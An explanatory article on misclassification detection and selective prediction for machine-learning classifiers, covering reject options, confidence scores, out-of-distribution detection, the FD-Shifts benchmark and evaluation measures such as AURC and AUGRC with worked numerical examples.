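# Detecting a Model's Ordinary Errors: Misclassification Detection and Selective Prediction

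## What a reject option is and what it leaves undetected

Misclassification detection is the task of identifying which of a trained model's outputs are wrong while the model is in use. In machine learning, a model is a program that has learned from examples how to get from an input (a photograph, a scan, a loan application) to an output. Selective prediction builds on misclassification detection by withholding outputs that are likely to be wrong and leaving those inputs to something else, often a person. Both tasks concern ordinary errors, which a model makes even on in-distribution inputs, meaning inputs drawn from the same population as its training data. For example, a program trained on many thousands of handwritten digits will still read some 3s as 8s.

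A standard model returns an output for every input (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*), and a wrong output has the same form as a right one, so by default nothing marks these mistakes. A wrong output that the system accepts and passes on without a warning is a silent failure. A reject option is a rule that withholds the model's output on some inputs to make silent failures rarer. Withholding an output is called rejecting or abstaining, and whatever the system does next is the fallback. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives some typical fallbacks: a radiologist reviews a scan when the model is uncertain whether a tumour is benign, and a self-driving car slows down or stops in dense fog.

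### From scores to a decision

The simplest setting is classification, where the output is one label from a fixed list. A neural network that classifies does not produce the label directly. It first computes one number per class, and these raw scores can be of any size, positive or negative. A function named softmax then turns them into numbers that are all positive and add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total:

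pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i and pᵢ is its softmax probability. Suppose a digit reader has only three classes, 8, 3 and 5. For a clearly written 8, the raw scores might be 5, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. For a scrawled digit, they might be 2.5, 2 and 1, which gives 54.7%, 33.1% and 12.2%. The network labels both as 8 because that class has the highest probability, so someone who sees only the label can't tell the two cases apart.

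A reject option uses that difference. It needs a threshold and a confidence score, a number attached to each output and used to rank outputs from most to least trustworthy. The system accepts an output if its score reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. The most common score for a classifier is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) lists it under its other name, softmax response. With the threshold at 90%, the system would accept the clear 8 and reject the scrawl.

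Although the scores add up to 1, a score of 93.6% does not necessarily mean that the label is right 93.6% of the time. A network whose stated confidence matches its observed accuracy is called calibrated, and a network may not be calibrated. A reject option does not need calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defends softmax scores by arguing that an ideal score would rank every wrong output below every right one, and that its absolute values would not matter. If every score and the threshold were halved, the system would accept and reject the same inputs.

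No real score achieves that ideal order. A perfect rejector would have to compare each output with the truth, and if the truth were available, nobody would need the model. The score is therefore only a proxy for correctness, so the rule rejects some correct outputs that get low scores and accepts some wrong outputs that get high scores.

### A short history

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work that C.-K. Chow published in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rejection rule and relates the errors a recognition system makes to the inputs it rejects. Over the following decades, researchers added reject options to many kinds of model, including nearest-neighbour classifiers (which label an input by its most similar training examples), support vector machines and small neural networks. When Geifman and El-Yaniv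 took up deep networks, the many-layered kind behind modern image recognition, in 2017, they wrote that the field was about 60 years old and had not yet considered them. Their method sets a threshold on a score such as MSP so that the error rate stays within a chosen limit with high probability. Interest has grown since, largely because people now use deep networks where mistakes have serious consequences.

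### Counting what gets through

Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 inputs and gets 500 wrong. Its reject option withholds 1,000 outputs, of which 350 are wrong and 650 are correct. Of the 9,000 accepted outputs, 150 are wrong. Five rates describe different aspects of this outcome.

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the output, here 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted outputs, here 150 out of 9,000, or 1.67%. Without the reject option the error rate was 5%, so accepted outputs are wrong a third as often as the classifier's outputs overall.

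The silent-failure rate is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong and the system accepts. Here it is the same 150 errors divided by all 10,000 inputs, or 1.5%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call it generalized risk and explain why both figures are useful. Selective risk suits a patient who wants to know the chance that a result the system has already accepted is wrong. The silent-failure rate suits an operator who wants to know, before the system accepts or rejects an input, how likely it is to end in an unnoticed mistake. The silent-failure rate always equals the selective risk multiplied by the coverage, so the two are close at 90% coverage but would be far apart at 20%.

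Detection probability is the share of the model's errors that the reject option catches, here 350 out of 500, or 70%. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the rule withholds, here 650 out of 9,500, or 6.8%. The fallback has to handle these correct outputs as well as the errors. If a person reviews everything the rule rejects, about two in three of the outputs they review will be correct.

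*Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) describes a system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that read hand-printed digits from 2,100 forms. A neural network had one output for each possible digit and chose the digit with the strongest output. If that output fell below a threshold, the digit went to a human typist. With no rejection, the system read 94.1% of digits correctly. When it rejected the least confident 10%, accuracy on the rest rose to 97.8%. These figures imply that the rule caught about two-thirds of the errors and withheld about 6% of the correct readings, close to the rates in the invented example above.

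As the threshold rose further, each additional rejection caught fewer errors. At 20% rejection, the same arithmetic gives a detection probability of about 82% and a false-rejection rate of 16%. At 50% rejection, the rule caught about 93% of the errors, but the typist had to key 47% of the digits that the machine had read correctly, and the machine was meant to save typing. Among the most confident tenth of all readings, about 6 in 1,000 were still wrong, and no threshold that left the system useful would have rejected those.

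Some of the system's mistakes also began before classification. Garris and Wilson show a handwritten 5 and 6 that touch. An earlier component cut them out as a single image, and the network, which had to assign a digit to every image it received, labelled the pair a 7. As a result, one digit was missing from the record and another was wrong. Garris and Wilson describe such undetected faults as cascading, because each later component processes the damaged result as if it were correct.

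### A better classifier that hides more of its errors

A second, much better classifier makes only 100 errors on 10,000 inputs. Its reject option also withholds 1,000 outputs, but only 40 of these are errors, so the other 60 errors get through.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before rejection | 500 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 350 | 40 |
| Errors accepted | 150 | 60 |
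| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 1.67% | 0.67% |
| Silent-failure rate | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Detection probability | 70% | 40% |
| False-rejection rate | 6.8% | 9.7% |

The two have equal coverage, but the second has clearly lower selective risk. It also lets fewer errors through, so it is the better choice for these 10,000 inputs. However, its reject option is worse at detecting errors. It misses 60% of them and withholds more correct outputs. The 40% it catches is more than the 10% that rejecting 1,000 inputs at random would catch on average, but well below the first's 70%.

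The second system looks good because of its classifier. Without the reject option, its error rate would be 1%, which is already lower than the first system's 1.67% with the reject option on. A low selective risk is therefore no evidence that a system is detecting errors.

This pattern is plausible because, as a classifier improves, the first mistakes to disappear may well be the borderline ones that a low score would have flagged. The remaining mistakes may be those it makes with high confidence. Whether this happens in a given system needs to be measured, and accuracy on accepted outputs alone will not show it. Traub and colleagues describe two ways to prevent silent failures, making fewer errors and detecting those that remain, and they want evaluations to cover both. A single figure that combines the two is useful for comparing whole systems, but a buyer cannot tell from it whether a system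 scores well because it makes few errors or because it detects them well.

The distinction matters in practice when the error rate changes. Suppose both classifiers move to harder material, each now makes 500 errors in 10,000, and each rule still catches the same share of errors as before. The first system still lets 150 errors through, while the second lets through 300, five times as many as before. In a real case the shares would probably change, for better or worse. But a safety argument based on the second system's 0.67% depended on errors staying rare.

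The usual ways of setting a threshold do not guard against this. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe three. A designer can fix the coverage and minimise selective risk. For 90% coverage, the designer sets the threshold so that a tenth of the scores on held-out data, which was not used in training, fall below it. A designer can instead cap selective risk and maximise coverage. The third way, which derives from Chow, is to assign a penalty to a rejection relative to an error and minimise the total penalty. This penalty is often hard to set; Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that disengages.

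None of these three problems includes detection probability. If a designer wants the highest possible coverage with a selective risk of at most 1%, the optimal solution for the second classifier is to accept all 10,000 inputs, because its error rate is already 1%. This meets the specification with 100% coverage, but the reject option catches no errors.

### Prevention and detection in engineering

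Safety engineers have long distinguished preventing failures from detecting them. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that reliability engineers developed in the late 1950s to study malfunctions in military systems, analysts write down how each part of a system could fail, what would cause the failure and what it would do to the rest of the system. They also record the safeguards against harm. Johnson's *FMECA*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Glasgow, separates controls that prevent a failure or make it rarer from controls that detect its cause, or detect the failure itself before the product reaches the customer, which may be the next operation in the line. A detection control is a measure people rely on to reveal a failure or its cause before it does harm. Traditionally, many such controls are tests and inspections done before a product ships, whereas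 a reject option has to work during use, on each input as it arrives. The car industry's current FMEA handbook, which the American industry group AIAG wrote with its German counterpart, the VDA, also covers detection during use. It has a new chapter on monitoring and system response, according to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*. In FMEA's terms, the second classifier is better at preventing errors, but its reject option is the weaker detection control.

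## Ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs

A detection control for a classifier has to reveal wrong outputs, but many published methods look for unfamiliar inputs instead. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs unlike the training data, so it can miss errors on familiar inputs and flag unfamiliar inputs that the model classifies correctly. People use it as a safeguard because they expect a network to do well on inputs like its training data and badly on others.

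An input can be unfamiliar in two main ways. Under covariate shift, the input looks different from the training data but still belongs to a known class, like a snowy street when the network was trained on sunny ones. Under new-class shift, also called semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the network's classes, so any label it could give is wrong.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. The examples cover all four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar input and right or wrong prediction.

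| Input | Label | Example | Ideal OOD detector | Ideal misclassification detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | An unaltered photograph of a cat, labelled cat | Accepts | Accepts |
| Familiar | Wrong | An unaltered photograph of a frog, labelled as something else | Accepts | Flags |
| Unfamiliar | Right | A heavily brightened photograph of a cat, still labelled cat | Flags | Accepts |
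| Unfamiliar | Wrong | A dinosaur, which is not one of the ten classes | Flags | Flags |

The two detectors give opposite results for the frog and the brightened cat. In a test of OOD detection, a detector scores well by accepting the frog and flagging the cat. In misclassification detection, the first is a silent failure and the second is a false rejection. The first classifier in the previous section made 500 errors on 10,000 inputs. If all of those inputs were familiar, a perfect OOD detector would accept every output and catch none of the errors.

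### The FD-Shifts benchmark

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argued that the field's evaluations often didn't match its stated purpose. Researchers in misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and predictive uncertainty all aimed to catch a classifier's failures, but each group used its own tests and rarely compared its methods with the others'. OOD researchers in particular scored their methods by whether they detected images from outside the training distribution (an outlier label), although their stated purpose required scoring them by whether they detected images the classifier got wrong (a failure label).

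Jaeger and colleagues give two reasons why labeling inputs as outliers is a poor stand-in for labeling the model's errors. First, under covariate shift, what counts as an outlier is partly a matter of opinion. If a network learned to tell apes from bears, people could disagree about whether an ape of a breed missing from the training images is an outlier. Second, the outlier label rewards a score for keeping every image from the original source, including those the network misclassifies.

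The FD-Shifts benchmark tested how well confidence scores identified a model's actual failures. It used six image collections: camera-trap photographs of animals, tissue slides, everyday categories from ImageNet, house numbers, CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100. Besides familiar test images, it included unseen varieties of known classes, 15 kinds of image corruption at five intensities, and new classes, some similar to the known ones and some unrelated.

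The scores came from all four fields. Some used the softmax output directly, as in MSP. Others averaged it over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Still others used the network's largest raw output before softmax, or a confidence output it had learned to produce. The Mahalanobis distance measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training classes. Jaeger and colleagues compared the scores by selective risk averaged over all thresholds, where lower is better.

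None of the published methods beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. On familiar images and under covariate shift, MSP or its dropout average was the best score or close to it. The results for one type of network, the vision transformer, show the pattern:

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
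| Camera traps, familiar | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Camera traps, new species | 26.7% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100, with similar new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, with new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |

OOD scores did best as a group when the new classes were largely unrelated to the old ones. Results were mixed when the new classes were similar, as the camera-trap and CIFAR-10 rows show.

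One trained score, ConfidNet, had originally appeared to beat the dropout average on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that ConfidNet ranked errors better, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate, enough to give it the lower average selective risk. They also found that the usual 32-bit precision worsens MSP's performance, because many high probabilities round to exactly 1 and their order is lost. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision cut the average selective risk from 0.35% to 0.10%, so earlier comparisons may have understated how good MSP was.

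The result for ordinary errors has held up. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) applied the same protocol to 22 scores, several of them newer. Scores computed from softmax probabilities were still the best at finding errors on familiar images, for both types of network tested. Other families of scores did better on new classes, and the best family depended on the network and on how far the new images were from the old. All four data sets were small or medium-sized. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise reports that methods optimised for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting failures.

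*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) offers an explanation of why newer OOD detectors looked better on older benchmarks. The paper tested nine detectors on 13 network designs, using new-class images selected by hand to resemble ImageNet in everything but class. The newer detectors were barely better than MSP at detecting the new classes. Their earlier gains had come from giving higher scores to familiar images that the network misclassified. This improves results on an OOD benchmark, but it makes a reject option let more errors through unflagged.

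### How many errors a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right, and out-of-model-scope detection as the task of finding inputs outside that set. For classification, this task extends misclassification detection to inputs of every kind. Two networks trained on the same data have different scopes, so the ideal detector for one is not ideal for the other.

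They took three familiar data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) and paired each with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. They knew which data set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the errors it caught.

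The detector's median detection probability was below 93% on new classes, where such a detector should do best, though every rejection there was justified. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

These figures depend heavily on the mix of inputs. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 93.7% of familiar images correctly. If half of all inputs belonged to new classes, a perfect OOD detector would catch about 94% of that network's errors. If only one input in 100 belonged to a new class, it would catch about 14%, because nearly all the errors would be on familiar images. Most deployed systems probably see a far smaller share of new-class inputs than half, so the 93% may well overstate how many errors OOD detection would catch in practice.

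The same study compared six real detectors and found that their ranking depended on whether the target was errors or unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects inputs whose features fall outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues improved it by leaving out training images that the network misclassified, which raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

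### The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs still matter, because a classifier can be confident about something it has never seen. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a network that learned only to tell cars from trucks. If a dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network may label it a truck with high confidence. They also tested 14 ImageNet networks with scores computed from the network's outputs, including MSP. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, these scores on average also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. MSP may therefore be the best score overall and still accept most inputs from new classes.

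Unfamiliarity can also be a good reason to reject when nobody knows how accurate the network is under the new conditions. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Rejecting every image at the last step would withhold some correct labels, but most of the withheld labels would be wrong. An operator without labelled images from the new conditions cannot measure the network's accuracy there, and may reasonably prefer to reject.

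Detectors built on a classifier are also unreliable at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Measured by Mahalanobis distance, a randomly chosen dog image looked less familiar than a randomly chosen image from the training classes 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats. Training a network to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images helped on most tests with new classes, but it cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. Designers who want a network to classify foggy images correctly may therefore not want to train it to treat fog as unfamiliar.

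### Judging both kinds of input together

A deployed system receives familiar and unfamiliar inputs in one stream, and should reject errors on the first and new classes among the second. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the ideal rule for such a stream, assuming that the designer knows both distributions. It rejects an input when this score is too high:

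s(x) = r(x) + μ · g(x)

Here r(x) is the expected loss if the system accepts the classifier's label, which is simply the chance of an error when every error costs 1. The ratio g(x) compares how likely the input is under the unfamiliar distribution with how likely it is under the familiar one. The weight μ sets the balance between them. In the version of the rule based on costs, it is

μ = (cost of accepting an unfamiliar input − cost of rejecting it) × π / (1 − π)

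where π is the share of unfamiliar inputs. If the two costs are 1 and 0 and 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, μ is about 0.01. An input ten times likelier under the unfamiliar distribution then adds about 0.1 to the score, as much as a 10% chance of error would. If 20% of inputs are unfamiliar, the same input adds 2.5, which would normally settle the matter. With no unfamiliar inputs, the second term disappears and only the chance of error counts.

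In practice, nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, so g(x) has to be a guess. Still, the formula shows why a score built for only one of the two purposes will usually not be enough. Franc and colleagues suggest combining two existing scores, one for each term.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) apply this to evaluation in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Their system accepts an output only if an OOD score and a confidence score both reach their thresholds. They count an accepted unfamiliar input as an error and measure coverage on familiar inputs only. One of their two measures, DS-AURC, finds the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage, then averages those risks across levels. The table compares MSP alone with MSP plus whichever second score did best in each row.

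| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | MSP alone | MSP and a second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | Near | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet | Far | 9.8% | 7.7% |

Unfamiliar images are "near" if they resemble the familiar ones and "far" if they don't, but the border is set by convention. This study counts Tiny ImageNet as near to CIFAR-100, while FD-Shifts counts it as far. The second score cut the average risk by 15% and 21% on far images but only by 3% and 6% on near ones.

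Even these gains are optimistic, because the measure uses the thresholds that work best on the test data, so two scores can never do worse than one. A fairer experiment set the thresholds in advance, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, and then tested them with handwritten digits instead. It used the study's other measure, DS-F1, which combines the share of accepted outputs that are correct with the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. DS-F1 has a maximum of 100, and higher is better. The confidence score alone reached 24.4, the OOD score alone 24.9 and the pair 26.0. With thresholds chosen on the digits themselves, the pair would have reached 31.9. Two scores still beat one, but much of the possible benefit was lost when the unfamiliar inputs differed from those used to set the thresholds.

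Li, Sha and colleagues also propose a training recipe, SURE+, which blends training images with one another and distorts their pixels. It also steers the network towards parameters where small changes do little harm, and uses a running average of the parameters as the final network. On CIFAR-100, SURE+ raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With MSP as the only score, it reduced the average risk from 20.2% to 17.3% on near images and from 36.8% to 31.4% on far ones. The improvement on near images is several times what any second score achieved with the ordinary network, but part of it comes from the classifier's higher accuracy rather than better detection. SURE+ also did well on ImageNet, although some older recipes had lower risk on near images when paired with a suitable second score.

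### Three hard cases

Suppose a neural network was trained on 100,000 camera-trap photographs, only five of which show pangolins. A new photograph of a pangolin is rare but in-distribution, because the training data came from a population that includes pangolins. Li, Lu and colleagues likewise note that an input from a sparse region of the training distribution need not indicate any shift. If the network labels the pangolin an armadillo, this is an ordinary error. A distance-based detector might flag the photograph because few training images lie near it, and an OOD benchmark would count this useful warning as a false alarm.

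Researchers disagree about whether a blurred photograph of a known class is an unfamiliar input. Guérin and colleagues count blurred images as unfamiliar. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on OOD detection, treats images of known classes as in-distribution whatever their lighting, style or quality, since the classifier should be able to handle them. Flagging the blurred photograph is therefore correct under the first convention and wrong under the second. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which left the network's label unchanged but lowered the image's rank under two OOD scores by 38% and 40%. In misclassification detection, the system should accept the zoomed image because its label is still right.

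The failure label is hard to assign when the correct answer is unclear. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but carry one official label. Networks are less certain about these images, and Li, Lu and colleagues found that output-based scores barely separated them from images of new classes, even though they are in-distribution. Low confidence is reasonable here, but whether the output counts as an error depends on which object the annotator chose. Violins and violas pose a similar problem. Yang and colleagues found them nearly impossible to tell apart without comparing their sizes side by side. Guérin and colleagues' description of out-of-model-scope detection as unambiguous therefore holds only where people agree on the right answer.

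### Whether "in-distribution" depends on the model

Whether an input came from the training population does not depend on the network. For example, a hospital can know that a scan came from the same machine and the same group of patients as the training scans without running the classifier.

It is much harder to tell an input's source from the input alone, because two populations can produce the same image. Guérin and colleagues go further and argue that only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. Checking an input against the list of training classes may not settle whether it is new either. Yang and colleagues describe a network trained to separate dogs from vehicles. A cat belongs to neither class, but if the network has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, the cat is just an unusual animal. Whether the cat counts as new therefore depends on what the network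 learned.

Some researchers therefore include the model in the definition. Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a set of images OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit, which works for sets but not for single images. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) defines "in-distribution" images as those on which the model's prediction meets human expectations. This gives a clear target, which in practice is the same as that of misclassification detection. But under this definition, the familiar frog that the network misclassifies no longer counts as in-distribution. Treating origin and correctness as separate properties avoids this problem. A developer with labelled test data can record both for each image and count all four combinations, including the familiar errors that an OOD detector is supposed to accept.

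## Measuring how well a rejection rule finds errors

Coverage, selective risk and the other rates defined so far depend on the threshold. A developer who is still choosing between confidence scores may not have a threshold yet, so researchers usually evaluate every possible threshold and summarize the results in one number. They use several such numbers, which can rank the same systems differently.

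### The curves and the areas under them

A risk-coverage curve shows selective risk at every level of coverage. To draw it, an evaluator sorts the outputs on a labelled test set from most to least confident. The evaluator accepts the first output, then the first two, and so on, and plots the error rate among accepted outputs at each step. At 100% coverage, selective risk equals the classifier's overall error rate. For the digit reader from 1992, the curve would pass through about 0.6% at 10% coverage, 2.2% at 90% and 5.9% at 100%.

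The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk across all coverage levels, so lower is better. It depends on how many errors the classifier makes and on where the score ranks them. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the system must accept errors once it has accepted every correct output.

Excess AURC (e-AURC), introduced by Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv in 2018, subtracts the AURC of that perfect ranking. It still depends on the model's error rate, although it was meant to measure ranking alone. With error rate e, a random ranking has an average AURC of e, and a perfect one has e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). The e-AURC of a random ranking is therefore −(1 − e) ln(1 − e). This is 0.049 at an error rate of 5%, about five times the 0.010 at 1%, even though a random ranking is equally useless at both. Traub and colleagues cite two studies that also found that e-AURC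 doesn't isolate ranking, but some researchers still treat it as if it does. *Better than Average* (2026), a paper on image segmentation, describes it as making the model's own performance irrelevant.

Failure AUROC measures only how well the confidence score ranks outputs. It is the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which here plots detection probability against false-rejection rate as the threshold rises. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen error. A random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, whatever the error rate.

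An evaluator can also read a single point off the ROC curve, such as the false-rejection rate at a fixed detection probability. If the rule must catch 95% of errors, for example, this rate is the share of correct outputs that the fallback will have to handle. Many papers report a similar-looking figure, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, but its meaning depends on what counts as positive. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) counts in-distribution inputs as positives in its OOD experiments. If correct outputs are the positives, the figure is the share of errors the system accepts when it accepts 95% of correct outputs.

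Traub and colleagues proposed the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) in 2024. The curve plots the silent-failure rate instead of selective risk, and this rate never falls as coverage rises. AUGRC is the average of this rate over all levels of coverage.

### Why a few confident errors dominate AURC

Suppose a classifier makes three errors on ten inputs, and three confidence scores rank the outputs differently. Position 1 is the most confident.

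| Score | Positions of the errors | AURC | Failure AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 10 | 0.324 | 0.67 | 0.115 |
| B | 5, 7, 8 | 0.166 | 0.67 | 0.115 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 0.197 | 0.57 | 0.135 |

A and B have the same failure AUROC, but B has about half the AURC. C has a worse failure AUROC than A but still a much lower AURC. A's AURC is high because its most confident output is wrong. Selective risk is 100% when the system accepts only that output, then falls to 50%, 33% and so on as the system also accepts correct outputs. That error contributes 0.293 of A's AURC of 0.324.

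If the output with the t-th highest confidence is an error, it adds 1/k to the selective risk whenever the system accepts k outputs and k is at least t. A high-ranked error therefore counts at nearly every threshold, and it counts most when the system accepts few outputs. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weight for unlimited data. If an error's confidence exceeds that of a share G of all outputs, its weight in AURC is −ln(1 − G). This is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking, 4.6 at the 99th percentile and 9.2 at the 99.99th, and it grows without limit as G approaches 1. In AUGRC the weight is G, because the system accepts the error at that share of coverage levels, so the most confident error possible counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

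### Five requirements and a new ranking

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

1. It should reflect both the classifier's performance and how well the score ranks errors.
2. If one of these improves and the other stays the same, the measure should improve.
3. Its assessment of the ranking should correspond to how many swaps separate that ranking from a perfect one.
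4. It should work with any confidence score, including one that doesn't come from the classifier's own output.
5. It should work with other kinds of error than right or wrong, such as how badly an image segment misses its object.

AURC fails the second and third requirements, as the table above illustrates. By their assessment, e-AURC fails those two and the fifth. Failure AUROC ignores the classifier's error rate, so it fails the first two, and it works only when each output is either right or wrong, so it also fails the fifth. AUGRC meets all five, but the same people wrote the list and proposed the measure, so this is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems. The second requirement is hard to dispute for anyone comparing whole systems. The first depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and someone who wants to know only how well a reject option finds errors has reason to reject it.

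To test whether the choice of measure matters on real data, one study re-ranked 13 confidence scores on the six data sets of FD-Shifts, whose designers had recommended AURC. Switching from AURC to the other measure changed the three best scores on five of the six data sets. The rankings under each measure were stable when the test data were resampled 500 times, so the chance selection of test images is unlikely to explain the difference. Under either measure, no score beat MSP consistently across all the experiments.

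The clearest reversal was on CIFAR-10. One system used DeepGamblers, a training method that gives the classifier an extra output for abstaining. The other used Monte Carlo dropout and measured how spread out the averaged probabilities were. The DeepGamblers system was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but the dropout system had the better AURC. A few of the DeepGamblers system's 446 errors caused the difference. Its four most confident errors produced the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve, up to about 27% coverage. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly have measured mistakes in the test set. Under AUGRC, DeepGamblers moved from eighth place to third and the dropout score from fifth to seventh.

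### The AUGRC formula

When every output is either right or wrong, AUGRC depends only on the error rate e and the failure AUROC. To see why, suppose we draw two inputs at random and use the confidence score of the first as the threshold, which makes every level of coverage equally likely. AUGRC is then the chance that the output for the second input is wrong and the system accepts it.

With probability e², the classifier gets both inputs wrong. Neither error is more likely to have the higher score, so the system accepts the second half of the time, which contributes e²/2. With probability e(1 − e), the first output is correct and the second is wrong. The system accepts the second only if the error has the higher score, and the chance of that is 1 − AUROC. Adding the two cases gives

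AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + e²/2

For a classifier with a 5% error rate and a failure AUROC of 0.90, the two terms of AUGRC are 0.00475 and 0.00125, which sum to 0.0060. For a classifier with a 1% error rate and a failure AUROC of 0.80, they are 0.00198 and 0.00005, which sum to about 0.0020. The second classifier's AUGRC is about a third of the first's, and therefore better, even though its confidence scores separate errors from correct outputs less well.

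The error rate can completely outweigh the quality of the ranking. If the second classifier's confidence scores were random, its AUGRC would be 0.0050, still better than the first classifier's 0.0060. The first classifier would need a failure AUROC of about 0.98 to match the second's actual AUGRC of 0.0020. A good AUGRC, like a low selective risk, is therefore not evidence that the reject option works.

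### Replies and newer proposals

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, chose e-AURC over AUGRC to test Android malware detectors. They wanted a measure that emphasises confident errors, because these stay accepted as the threshold rises and no analyst sees them. They accept that e-AURC still depends on the error rate, and they report it beside a measure of the classifier's performance. The choice made little difference to their results, since the two measures ranked the detectors in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is identical). Their preference makes sense for a system that will accept only its most confident outputs, but where test labels are unreliable, e-AURC also gives a few bad labels a great deal of influence.

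Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *One Score, Two Decisions*. If two confidence scores belong to the same classifier, e is the same for both, so the formula ranks them in the same order as failure AUROC. A paper that reports both measures for such a pair has therefore made only one comparison, and its AUGRC result is not independent evidence for its failure AUROC result.

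The numbers also depend on how people compute them, so it is risky to compare values across papers. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, joins the points of the AUGRC curve with straight lines, as the table above does. Adding up the points as a staircase instead raises the result by e/2N, which can change which of two systems scores better. For AURC, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that its integration method gives slightly larger values than some others, and that pooling the results of five separately trained models can give a noticeably different value from averaging their five AURCs.

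Kuboyama also asked how many labelled examples a comparison needs. When comparing two systems' accuracy, examples on which they agree don't need labels because they can't change the result. Those examples can still affect a comparison of AUGRC, because the systems may rank the same error differently. In ten tests with pretrained image classifiers, identifying the best confidence score with certainty required between 68% and 91% of the 10,000 labels. Finding any score within 0.0005 of the best still required at least half of them.

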